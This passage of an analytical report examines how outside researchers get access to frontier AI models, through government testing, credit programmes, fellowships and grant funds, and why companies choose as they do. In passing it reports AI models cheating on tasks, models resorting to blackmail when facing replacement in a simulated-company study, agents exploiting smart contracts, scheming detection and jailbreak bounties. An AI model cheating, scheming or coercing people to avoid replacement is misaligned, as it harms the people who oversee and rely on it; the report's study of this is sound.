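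The award averages $7 million a year, less than a tenth of UIDP's estimate of private contributions to the pilot, so NAIRR will still depend heavily on what agencies and companies choose to give. It also has no permanent authorisation from Congress, so a later administration could wind it down more easily than a programme required by law.

NAIRR's priorities have also shifted. The May 2024 call listed research on "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy" as a focus area. By September 2025, the closest focus area combined scientific discovery with "AI interpretability, security and trust". Much safety research would still qualify, but reviewers score proposals on how well they fit the focus areas, and someone studying whether a model might deceive its developers now has a less direct case for that fit.

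### What the small model pledges show

A critic could conclude from these pledges that OpenAI and Anthropic had little interest in helping outside researchers. OpenAI's credits were a small part of the total, and Anthropic's pledge could reach even fewer people. Anthropic also limited its offer to climate research, though it described itself as a safety company in the same announcement. That choice made sense for NAIRR, since sustainability was one of the pilot's initial themes, but it didn't help researchers who wanted to find faults in Claude.

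The government built NAIRR mainly to supply computing. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* reports that it was created because academics often could not get the computing that AI research demands. NVIDIA and Microsoft sell computing, so they had more of what NAIRR needed. Microsoft's $20 million could also pay for OpenAI's models through Azure, so OpenAI's own pledge understates how much access researchers had to its models.

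Computing may also be more useful to scientists than credits of the same value. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers that cited AI models, with funding from many sources. Papers that acknowledged credits from a cloud or AI company were 3.8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar papers to use a model with downloadable weights. Papers that acknowledged donated hardware or supercomputer time were 1.1 points more likely to use one, and 1.1 points more likely to modify or build on a model. This is probably because researchers can run any available model on a donated machine but can spend credits only with the company that issued them. The result for credits is fragile, though, because it shrank to 1.1 points and lost statistical significance when the study included only papers with complete information on authors' countries.

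The reply explains why NVIDIA gave so much more than OpenAI, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic offered so little of what they had. Anthropic could have admitted 100 researchers instead of 10 without building a supercomputer. Haste is one possible excuse, since NSF had only 90 days to launch the pilot.

Tess deBlanc-Knowles, an NSF official, called the launch "just the beginning" and hoped to add more partners and resources. Two years later, NSF's list still showed the same pledges from OpenAI and Anthropic, though either company may have given more without NSF updating it.

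## Free credits for outside researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic also give credits to researchers through their own programmes. Like the credits they pledged to NAIRR, these cover only models that any paying customer in a supported country can use.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes

The terms in this table come from OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*:

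| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers at universities, research organisations and non-profits, especially those with little money | Researchers working on AI safety and alignment |
| Topics | Responsible use of AI, reducing its risks, and its effects on society | Safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Amount | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, or more in "rare special cases" |
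| Duration | 12 months | No expiry date given |
| Who decides, and when | OpenAI, every three months | Anthropic, on the first Monday of each month |
| Models | Public models only | Public models only |

OpenAI accepts a wider range of subjects. In its *Researcher Access Program application*, it suggests questions about fairness, misuse, economic effects and how people work with AI. An economist studying AI's effect on wages could apply to OpenAI but probably wouldn't qualify for Anthropic's programme.

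OpenAI's schedule is slow for a field that changes quickly. A researcher who applies in early April must wait for the June review, then another four to six weeks for the credits. OpenAI replaced its GPT-6 Sol model after seven days, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). The researcher can spend the credits on any public OpenAI model, but may have to redesign a study planned around an older model.

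Neither company mentions a right to approve findings in its programme description, though OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy. Credit recipients therefore seem freer to publish than OpenAI's private testers, who need written approval.

Anthropic says it excludes non-public models because offering them would make a free programme with so many applicants unsustainable. It reserves these models for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships".

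Recipients also have little chance to fine-tune a model, a middle level of access on Charnock and colleagues' scale. Anthropic's programme doesn't cover fine-tuning, and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users, according to its price list, *Flagship models*. A newcomer therefore can't use OpenAI's credits to test how easily further training would remove a model's refusals.

### What $1,000 buys

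Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among the models it compared in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Each costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Output tokens include any reasoning the model writes before it answers.

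Suppose a researcher sends one of these models a 1,000-token question (about 750 words) and the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. The question costs 0.8 cents and the output 16 cents, so $1,000 pays for about 5,950 runs.

AI agents cost far more to test because they take many steps. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting on nine benchmarks, including tests of coding, office work and scientific research. The average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

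| Test | Model | Cost per run | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question above | Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.8 cents | About 5,950 |
| The same question, at OpenAI's half-price rate for batches | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.4 cents | About 11,900 |
| The same question | GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model | 4.2 cents | About 23,800 |
| Average benchmark task at highest effort | Claude Fable 5.2 | $26.54 | 37 |
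| Average task at highest effort, from an earlier set of benchmarks | GPT-6.1 Sol | 72 cents | About 1,390 |

A study that needs only short answers can fit within this budget. To find out whether Fable 5.2 gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English, a researcher could write 100 questions in two versions and ask each version 25 times. Those 5,000 runs would cost $840.

The same money pays for very little research on agents. METR caught OpenAI's o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. If Fable 5.2 cheated that often, a researcher who could afford only 37 attempts would have a 69% chance of never seeing it cheat. The money also wouldn't cover a full set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis spent $8,708.20 on an earlier set for Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*.

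Falling prices help with some studies. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, performs about as well as September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, so researchers can run nearly seven times as many tests on a model of that ability on the same budget. But researchers testing whether the most capable model is dangerous still have to pay for that model.

Researchers who ask about dangerous subjects may not get answers from the model they chose. Anthropic redirects many biology and hacking questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable Opus models, so a study of what Fable 5.2 knows about viruses could partly measure what Opus knows.

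### Larger awards for scientists

Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives credits to scientists who use Claude in their own research. It initially offered up to $20,000, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). Anthropic now offers up to $50,000 per project, 50 times its usual award for safety research. It has backed "hundreds of projects", according to its *Claude Team plan for scientists*.

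Anthropic launched the programme to speed up scientific discovery, with a focus on biology. In July 2026 it invited projects on rare genetic diseases from academics and young biotechnology companies. It has since sought projects in other sciences, and has opened 10,000 places for scientists to get a year's subscription to Claude, free or at a discount.

The programme also gives Anthropic information and publicity. Its rules, updated in August 2026, require recipients to take part in surveys and interviews, and allow the company to use their names and photographs in advertising where the law permits. Anthropic lists no such conditions in its description of the safety programme.

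Anthropic can argue that scientific projects need more computing, and it wants to support "compute heavy-research". But research on AI agents also needs a lot of computing. At Fable 5.2's measured cost, $50,000 would pay for about 1,880 agent tasks instead of 37.

OpenAI also offers more to scientists than to people who study its models. In July 2026 it announced free access to its most advanced models for 100,000 academics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each gets a year of access roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month account. At that price, the access would be worth $240 million in total, close to the $250 million or more that OpenAI has pledged to outside science through 2027. Axios doesn't explain how OpenAI values the accounts, so they may use up less of the pledge than this suggests.

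Axios noted that this offer doesn't meet a central request from researchers who study AI itself. They want model weights and training data so they can examine how a model works and repeat each other's experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic reply that keeping the weights private helps prevent misuse.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google has the most similar programme, described in *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*. The company offers academics credits for its Gemini models and higher rate limits, which let them send more requests in a given time. It especially welcomes five kinds of research, one of which is designing evaluations, including safety tests. Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw the credits at its discretion, but it doesn't state how much credit it gives.

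Google's programme was still open in June 2026, according to a copy of its page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Google had promoted fine-tuning and access to word probabilities on an earlier version of the page as ways to study Gemini, but neither appeared in the June copy. Google may still have offered them to some customers.

xAI gave everyone $25 a month to try its API in late 2024, as a promotion for developers. Neither xAI nor Meta appears to run a standing credit programme for safety researchers, though Meta's Llama models are free to download.

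### When research looks like misuse

Researchers who test safeguards have to send the kinds of requests the safeguards are meant to stop. For example, a researcher testing whether Claude refuses to write phishing emails as reliably in Swahili as in English might ask for thousands of them, and the company's monitoring system could mistake her account for a criminal's.

Anthropic doesn't exempt credit recipients from its usage policy. Its staff take action "whenever an organization's prompt activity hits our violation rate thresholds". The programme's terms don't state those thresholds, so Priya can't tell how many requests she can safely send. Anthropic also recommends that large research programmes share a single account. If it suspended that account because of Priya's tests, her colleagues could lose access too.

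OpenAI lists misuse and red-teaming among the subjects it wants to support, but it holds recipients to its normal usage policy. It tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre. An appeal may restore their accounts, but their work stops while they wait.

Anthropic offers two other routes. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. If the company approves, it labels the account as exempt. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to its Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards people for finding weaknesses.

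The first route favours researchers with connections. Priya can't use it unless she knows someone at Anthropic, however careful her work is. Employees can vouch for researchers they know, which is useful when the research could produce dangerous material. But employees are more likely to know people who share their views, so independent critics may find it harder to get an exemption.

Anthropic has been more flexible with biologists. In its call for rare disease projects, Anthropic (2026) wrote that applicants whose work might trigger its biology filters "may be eligible for exemptions". There is a reasonable case for treating biologists differently from jailbreak researchers, because a drug researcher needs answers to a limited set of legitimate questions, while a jailbreak researcher seeks answers that Anthropic doesn't want anyone to have.

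### The safe harbour proposal

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules for testing and reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, developers would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. Many software companies already make the legal promise to people who look for security flaws.

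Someone has to check who deserves protection, because a criminal could pretend to be a researcher. The paper suggested that universities or other independent bodies could do this in advance. Otherwise, companies could at least explain their suspensions and offer a fair appeal. Longpre and colleagues didn't think the companies' own access programmes were enough, because a company that chooses its researchers can favour friendly ones. More than 100 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

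Developers have adopted parts of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The group reported that OpenAI, after seeing a draft, extended its existing legal protection for security researchers to some model safety research. Suspended researchers can also appeal through OpenAI's help centre, though OpenAI promises neither a deadline nor an independent reviewer in its FAQ. The published terms of the OpenAI and Anthropic credit programmes still don't protect recipients from suspension.

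Bug bounties give researchers clearer permission to attack a safeguard. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and in 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated GPT-5's biological safeguards. But the company chooses the target and pays only for a successful attack. Priya is measuring how often refusals fail in two languages, so she might learn something important without earning a reward. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty also required a non-disclosure agreement, a serious problem for an academic who needs to publish.

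### Volume and abuse

The companies' best defence is that they can't examine every researcher closely. Anthropic says it receives thousands of applications each month, sometimes thousands in a single week. In 2024 it asked alignment researchers to apply by email and promised to contact them within a few business days. It now uses a form and doesn't reply to applicants it rejects.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many applications it approves. If it accepted 2,000 a month, the credits would be worth $24 million a year at normal prices, though providing them would probably cost Anthropic less. Exemptions would also take staff time, because someone would have to check each researcher's identity and plans. A mistake could give a criminal permission to keep attacking Anthropic's safeguards.

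This is a good reason not to exempt every recipient automatically, but a weaker reason to have no open application for exemptions. Anthropic already has verification programmes that adjust its safeguards for security teams and life scientists. It could run a similar one for people who test the safeguards themselves, limited to the few applicants whose research requires an exemption. Universities could do some of the vetting, as Longpre and colleagues suggested, but Anthropic would then have to trust the universities' judgement about who should be allowed to look for dangerous answers.

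## Company fellowships and research grants

Free credits pay for a researcher's use of a model but not for the researcher's time. Anthropic and OpenAI also run fellowships and grant programmes that pay people to do safety research, and both give money to funds that other organisations manage. Neither company promises access to unreleased models through any of these programmes.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

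Anthropic announced its fellowship in late 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. They would spend six months on safety research with Anthropic mentors, without becoming employees. Each would aim to be the first or joint first author of a paper. The company mainly wanted to help mid-career engineers and scientists move into AI safety. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and thought supporting such people would speed up work on its own safety priorities.

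The length of Anthropic's fellowship has changed twice. In mid-2025 the company offered about two months, plus another four if the collaboration was going well. The 2026 fellowships last four months.

Anthropic says its US fellows get $3,850 a week if they start in or after July 2026. Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing and can use a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. Over four months, that is roughly $67,000 in pay and $60,000 in computing per fellow, so 200 fellows would cost the company about $25 million, not counting mentors' time. By comparison, Anthropic's usual credit award for safety research is $1,000.

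Applicants must be able to program in Python and have the right to work in the US, the UK or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. They don't need a doctorate or published papers. They go through a reference check, technical tests, interviews and a discussion about research. Constellation, which runs a shared workspace for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews.

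Mentors at Anthropic propose the fellowship projects. Fellows choose one and help shape it, but only within Anthropic's research priorities. A fellow who wanted to investigate whether Anthropic follows its own safety policy would need a mentor there willing to supervise the project.

Anthropic's fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as public APIs and models with downloadable weights. That wording allows exceptions, but Anthropic doesn't promise fellows access to Claude's weights or to unreleased models. It gave METR's team more access than it promises fellows.

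Each project is meant to produce a public result, usually a paper. Anthropic's job posting doesn't specify whether the company must approve a paper before publication.

In 2026 Anthropic expanded the programme beyond safety, adding fellowships in economics and policy, in making AI systems run better, and in reinforcement learning. One suggested reinforcement learning project would have fellows help develop Anthropic's product by building training environments "to improve Claude models at capabilities" in their own field.

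### How many fellows published or joined Anthropic

More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, according to Anthropic's call for its January 2027 cohort. The company has described their results differently over time, starting with Anthropic's posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts:

| Anthropic's statement | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Posting for May and July 2026 | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
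| Posting for July 2026 onwards | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort |
| Call for January 2027 | Over 65% of fellows have published work | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time |

If the latest percentages held for all 200 people, at least 130 fellows would have published work and at least 70 would have been hired. The number hired could be lower, because the hiring rate covers only past cohorts and the 200 may include fellows who haven't finished. Anthropic hasn't published the number of hires.

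The fall from 80% to 65% doesn't necessarily mean that fellows have become less productive. According to the second posting, the 80% figure is for a single cohort, and recent fellows may still be writing their papers. The measures also differ, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, or receive an offer and turn it down.

### What one study needed

Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked with colleagues to study what they called subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model that showed a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

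Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the training data. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had been developed from the same base model. A developer that trains a new model on an older one's output could therefore pass on a flaw that no filter catches.

The researchers have to train the student for this experiment, not only ask a model questions. But anyone with enough computing power can train a model with downloadable weights, so the experiment doesn't need an unreleased model or Anthropic's internal systems. The fellowship offered time, experienced mentors and money for repeated training runs. The same researchers could have done the work at a university that provided these things.

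Two other fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, helped produce free software for tracing some of the internal steps behind a model's answer. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can use it on models with downloadable weights but not on Claude.

### Do fellowships turn critics into recruits?

A sceptic could argue that Anthropic is hiring people who might otherwise have criticised it. More than a third of past fellows now work there, and Anthropic looks for applicants who "would be interested in a full-time role". A fellow who hopes for a job has a reason not to embarrass the company. In 2025 a fellow could also have worried about losing the four-month extension over an awkward project.

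However, many fellows were new to AI safety, so they were not established critics whom Anthropic silenced. Most also seem to have gone elsewhere afterwards, some to safety jobs at other organisations.

Fellows have also published findings that might bring Anthropic bad publicity, and the company advertises two of these studies to new applicants. In one, fellows put 16 frontier models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In the second study, other fellows built AI agents that found ways to steal $4.6 million from blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that handle digital money automatically.

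This is good evidence that fellows can publish bad news about AI models, but weaker evidence that they can criticise Anthropic. The company often argues that AI is dangerous, and these results support its case. A problem that affects the whole industry is also less embarrassing than one found only in Claude. Fellows' work can also help Anthropic directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples, and the method became a key part of the safeguards on Anthropic's more dangerous models.

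None of the fellows' projects that Anthropic highlights examines how well the company supervises its own AI agents or keeps its promises. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk reports partly because it had seen internal evidence. Even an independent-minded fellow could hardly do the same without similar access.

### OpenAI's grants

In December 2023, a year before Anthropic announced its fellowship, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The programme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, was for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, non-profits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI didn't state how much of the $10 million was its own.

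OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on the same problem, was responsible for the programme. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years, but dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. About 25 people remained on the team at the time, according to Fortune (2024). Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He later joined Anthropic, which listed him as a possible mentor for its 2026 fellows.

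The grants continued after the team ended. In September 2024 the University of Virginia announced that the computer scientist Yu Meng would receive $200,000 from OpenAI (*UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems*, 2024). Clayton, writing for the university, reported that OpenAI had funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or less than 2%. If OpenAI awarded the full $10 million, the average grant was also $200,000.

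Two months later, the University of Oxford announced an OpenAI grant to support Constantin Venhoff, a doctoral student (*Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research*, 2024). Venhoff's own research plans formed the core of the proposal, so he had more control over his topic than an Anthropic fellow who chooses from mentors' suggestions.

Both universities may have won their grants before the team ended and announced them later. OpenAI does not appear to have held a second round, so it seems to have honoured its existing commitments and then stopped the programme.

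### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers, running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, API credits and mentors from OpenAI. In return, they must produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, which also hosts Anthropic's fellows.

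OpenAI gives its fellows money and advice but says they "will not have internal system access", so they cannot examine how the company trains or supervises its models. The first fellows haven't finished, so it is too early to know how many will publish or join OpenAI.

Critics focused on the timing of the fellowship announcement, which came hours after *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and dropped safety from the main activities listed in its tax filings. Ronan Farrow, who co-wrote the article, pointed this out on social media, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). OpenAI had also closed a third team, Mission Alignment, that February.

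The magazine's reporters had asked OpenAI for interviews before publication, so the company probably knew an article was coming and could have timed the fellowship's announcement to soften the article's effect. But it could hardly have designed a five-month programme in a few hours. The more serious objection is that fellows without internal access can't do the work of a safety team inside the company. The Next Web noted that the fellowship keeps outside researchers "at arm's length" and doesn't restore what OpenAI had closed.

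OpenAI also funds research on AI's wider effects. In August 2026 it awarded $1 million to 14 projects on the economy and society (Chalfant, 2026, *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*). The recipients included the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. These grants may produce useful policy ideas, but studying AI's effects on taxes or jobs is different from testing OpenAI's models for danger.

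### The AI Safety Fund

A developer can let someone else choose grant recipients by giving money to a fund. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists a total of more than $10 million but not how much each company gave.

At first, the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund independently. The Frontier Model Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum is the developers' industry body, so the fund lost some of the independence that had made it more credible than a company's own grant programme.

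In December 2025 the AI Safety Fund announced more than $5 million for 11 recipients, selected from over 100 proposals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research and SecureBio among the recipients. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, when Meridian was still in charge. The Forum doesn't say who made the final choice.

Apollo's grant was for tools that detect scheming without looking inside a model, so the project didn't need special access. The grant didn't stop Apollo from publicly criticising OpenAI in 2026. This is only one case, and Apollo had already secured the money, but it suggests that a grant from a shared fund gives a single company little control over what a recipient says.

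The companies can still benefit from the research they help pay for, because it can produce tests they need. The fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, and OpenAI later used the test on GPT-5. Other researchers could use it too.

The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems. This could produce useful tools quickly, but it leaves less room for researchers to ask questions the companies haven't considered.

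### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute created a larger fund called the Alignment Project. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Successful applicants could receive £50,000 to £1 million and computing resources. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million.

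The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 of more than 800 proposals from 42 countries, and that 60 eventually won funding. Institute staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence this process and only allowed the institute to fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. The timing supports this, since applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its gift. OpenAI had much less control here than in its own fellowship, where it can choose the people and the priorities.

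Funders that are independent of the companies can still have conflicts of interest. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the fund's advisory board. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists a Google DeepMind researcher on the same board. The published accounts don't describe the advisers' role in individual decisions, and the field is small, so few experts lack ties to applicants or developers.

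The British government had promised a second round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute later closed applications and wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason for the change.

OpenAI argued that outside researchers were especially valuable for theoretical and exploratory work, but that they often have difficulty doing research that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing. The first point is reasonable, because a mathematician can study the limits of AI oversight without seeing an unreleased model. But OpenAI is partly responsible for the difficulty, since it could let some of these researchers use its unreleased models and did not offer this as part of its gift to the Alignment Project.

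## Which incentives explain these choices

The table sets the main access channels side by side. "Undisclosed" means that the terms are not public.

| Channel | Depth | Timing | Who selects | Payment | Publication | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards | Before release; up to 30 days under the 2026 order | Government asks, company agrees | No financial ties, according to OpenAI | Government publishes little | Voluntary on paper; exit terms undisclosed |
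| UK AISI | Unreleased models, some with reduced safeguards | Before release; days usually undisclosed | Company, though the White House has intervened | No financial ties, according to OpenAI | Institute publishes some results, sometimes after company review | Agreements don't bind either side |
| METR's model tests | Unreleased models, raw chain of thought, company information | One to three weeks | Company and METR agree | None, but free tokens | OpenAI approves the text; Anthropic can edit it | Undisclosed |
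| METR's company assessments | Internal models, or internal data and interviews | Four weeks in the pilot; 11 at Anthropic | Companies volunteer | None, but free tokens | No company veto, but companies can redact | Silent exit in the pilot |
| Contracted evaluators | Early versions, some with reduced safeguards | Usually three weeks or less before a launch | Company | Company often offers a fee | Company approves the text or writes its own | Undisclosed |
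| NAIRR | Public models | After release | NSF's reviewers, then a committee that includes providers | Free credits | NAIRR expects open results | Undisclosed |
| Companies' own credits | Public models | After release | Company | Usually up to $1,000 in credits | No approval right in the programme descriptions | Company can suspend accounts |
| Fellowships | Mostly public models and downloadable weights | Four to five months | Company | Stipend and computing | Public output expected; approval rights undisclosed | Undisclosed |

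OpenAI and Anthropic have used all eight channels. Google has used most of them, although it pledged software and data platforms to NAIRR instead of its best models. Meta took part in METR's pilot and works with outside evaluators, but has no announced agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has agreements with both governments and gave NAIRR cloud credits. xAI has signed an agreement with CAISI and gives METR free tokens.

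The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) offers the most direct comparison of how companies use outside testers. It graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. On risk assessment, which covers internal and outside testing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed. Five companies answered the institute's survey, but xAI did not, for the first time since the index began. Four companies reported outside tests of their flagship models before release:

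| Company and model | Outside organisations named | Deepest access | Longest test | Who reported the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI | Model with reduced safeguards; raw chain of thought if needed | Two to three weeks | OpenAI, and some testers after review |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased version with raw chain of thought | Not disclosed | Anthropic; UK AISI could publish after review |
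| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Google DeepMind, in summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Model with reduced safeguards | Not disclosed | Meta summarised Apollo's findings; other terms undisclosed |

The Future of Life Institute also looked at whether independent experts had checked companies' own dangerous-capability tests, and found no mention of such checks for the nine flagship models. The choice of model matters here, because METR had reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, but the index assessed Opus 4.7.

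OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the model was in broad use inside the company, while Meta reported that its outside tests finished before broad internal use. A developer worried mainly about what a model might do inside its own systems would finish outside testing first, as Meta did.

### Deep access for a few testers

Companies give unreleased models to a few testers they choose, and public models to nearly everyone who applies through an open programme. They do this partly because they want outside expertise. OpenAI gave biology and hacking specialists versions of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer requests, because refusals would have hidden what the specialists were trying to measure. An economist who studies how people use chatbots doesn't need such a version.

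But Anthropic's fellowship suggests that expertise alone doesn't determine who gets more access. If it did, companies would offer more to the best people in their open programmes. Anthropic vets its fellows, supervises their work and spends roughly $127,000 on each one's pay and computing over four months. Yet it doesn't promise them access to unreleased models, while METR's six-member team got almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

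Control over information explains the difference better. More than 200 fellows have passed through the programme, and Anthropic expects each to produce public work. They would have many more chances to leak a secret than six METR employees who work under strict confidentiality rules.

The best rival explanation is that most fellows don't need unreleased models. For example, the fellows who showed that one model could pass on a preference for owls to another could have used models with downloadable weights. This explanation is convincing for many projects, but mentors choose projects to suit the available access. A fellow who wanted to test how well Anthropic supervises its internal agents would need much more access.

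### The late agreements with CAISI

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced agreements with CAISI 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic reached theirs with its predecessor. The timing suggests that the motive was good standing with the government, because the announcement came a day after news that the White House was considering reviews of new models, which Axios described as a sharp change in approach.

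Companies that sold AI to public bodies also had a commercial reason to stay on good terms with government testers. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them. The plan was uncertain, and a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation".

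The strongest rival explanation is that developers wanted outside expertise. Models were becoming much better at hacking, and government specialists could test them in ways that private firms couldn't. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for hacking, but not the capability level that the threshold is meant to warn of. A developer in that position could have wanted the government's help regardless of politics.

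The three companies' other choices help to show which of these explanations fits. xAI's safety report on Grok 4.1 named no outside testers, and one of the index's reviewers found "gaping holes" in the company's risk assessment. If xAI had mainly wanted expertise, it could have hired Apollo or Irregular, as its competitors did. It signed with a government testing centre, and that government could obstruct its releases or buy its products. A desire for good standing with the government therefore explains xAI's choice better than a need for expertise.

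Microsoft announced a collaboration with UK AISI on the same day. Britain couldn't block its models, so Microsoft was probably seeking something besides the US government's approval. Google's behaviour fits either explanation.

The date of an agreement may not be when access began. NIST called the new agreements "expanded" collaborations, so some of these companies may already have been working with CAISI informally.

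It is also unclear how much companies expected to gain from cooperating. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported that questions remained about the trade-offs of giving the government early access under the June order. If the rewards were uncertain, companies probably cooperated more out of fear of worse treatment than in hope of a benefit.

### The US-first request

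In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access. News then emerged that the White House wanted American testers to get access first. According to Stan, Politico concluded that Anthropic appeared to have agreed.

Two of the six incentives, wanting outside expertise and fearing a catastrophe, should have pushed Anthropic towards UK AISI. The institute had been testing AI models' hacking abilities since 2023, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 and its public version had the strongest hacking abilities of any model it had released. A company driven mainly by either incentive would have wanted the institute's help with this model in particular.

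A general wish for secrecy doesn't explain the decision either, because Anthropic gave the same model to METR. METR (2026) reported that it could use Mythos 5.1 and see its reasoning for 10 business days. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee who tracks AI's contribution to research. Anthropic evidently had time to work with an outside tester before the launch.

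The best explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect its standing with the US government. UK AISI lost access while the White House wanted American testers to go first, and was testing another unreleased Anthropic model within weeks of the reported reversal. Anthropic also knew what the government could do, because in June the Commerce Department had barred all foreign nationals from using two of the company's models. Anthropic may have thought it had no realistic way to refuse, in which case its decision is better evidence of what it feared than of what it preferred.

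The main rival explanation is that Anthropic agreed with the White House's security argument and wanted American defenders to fix their systems first. This would explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but it explains the return of access less well, because each stronger model can find new flaws and the same argument would apply again. The security explanation remains possible, though, because no public account establishes whether American or British testers got Mythos 5.2 first.

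The link between the request and Anthropic's decision is an inference. Kelly reported the missing British test two weeks before the request became public, and Anthropic declined to comment on the request. There is even less evidence about OpenAI. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in early September, so OpenAI may not have held anything back.

### Internal models and the silent exit

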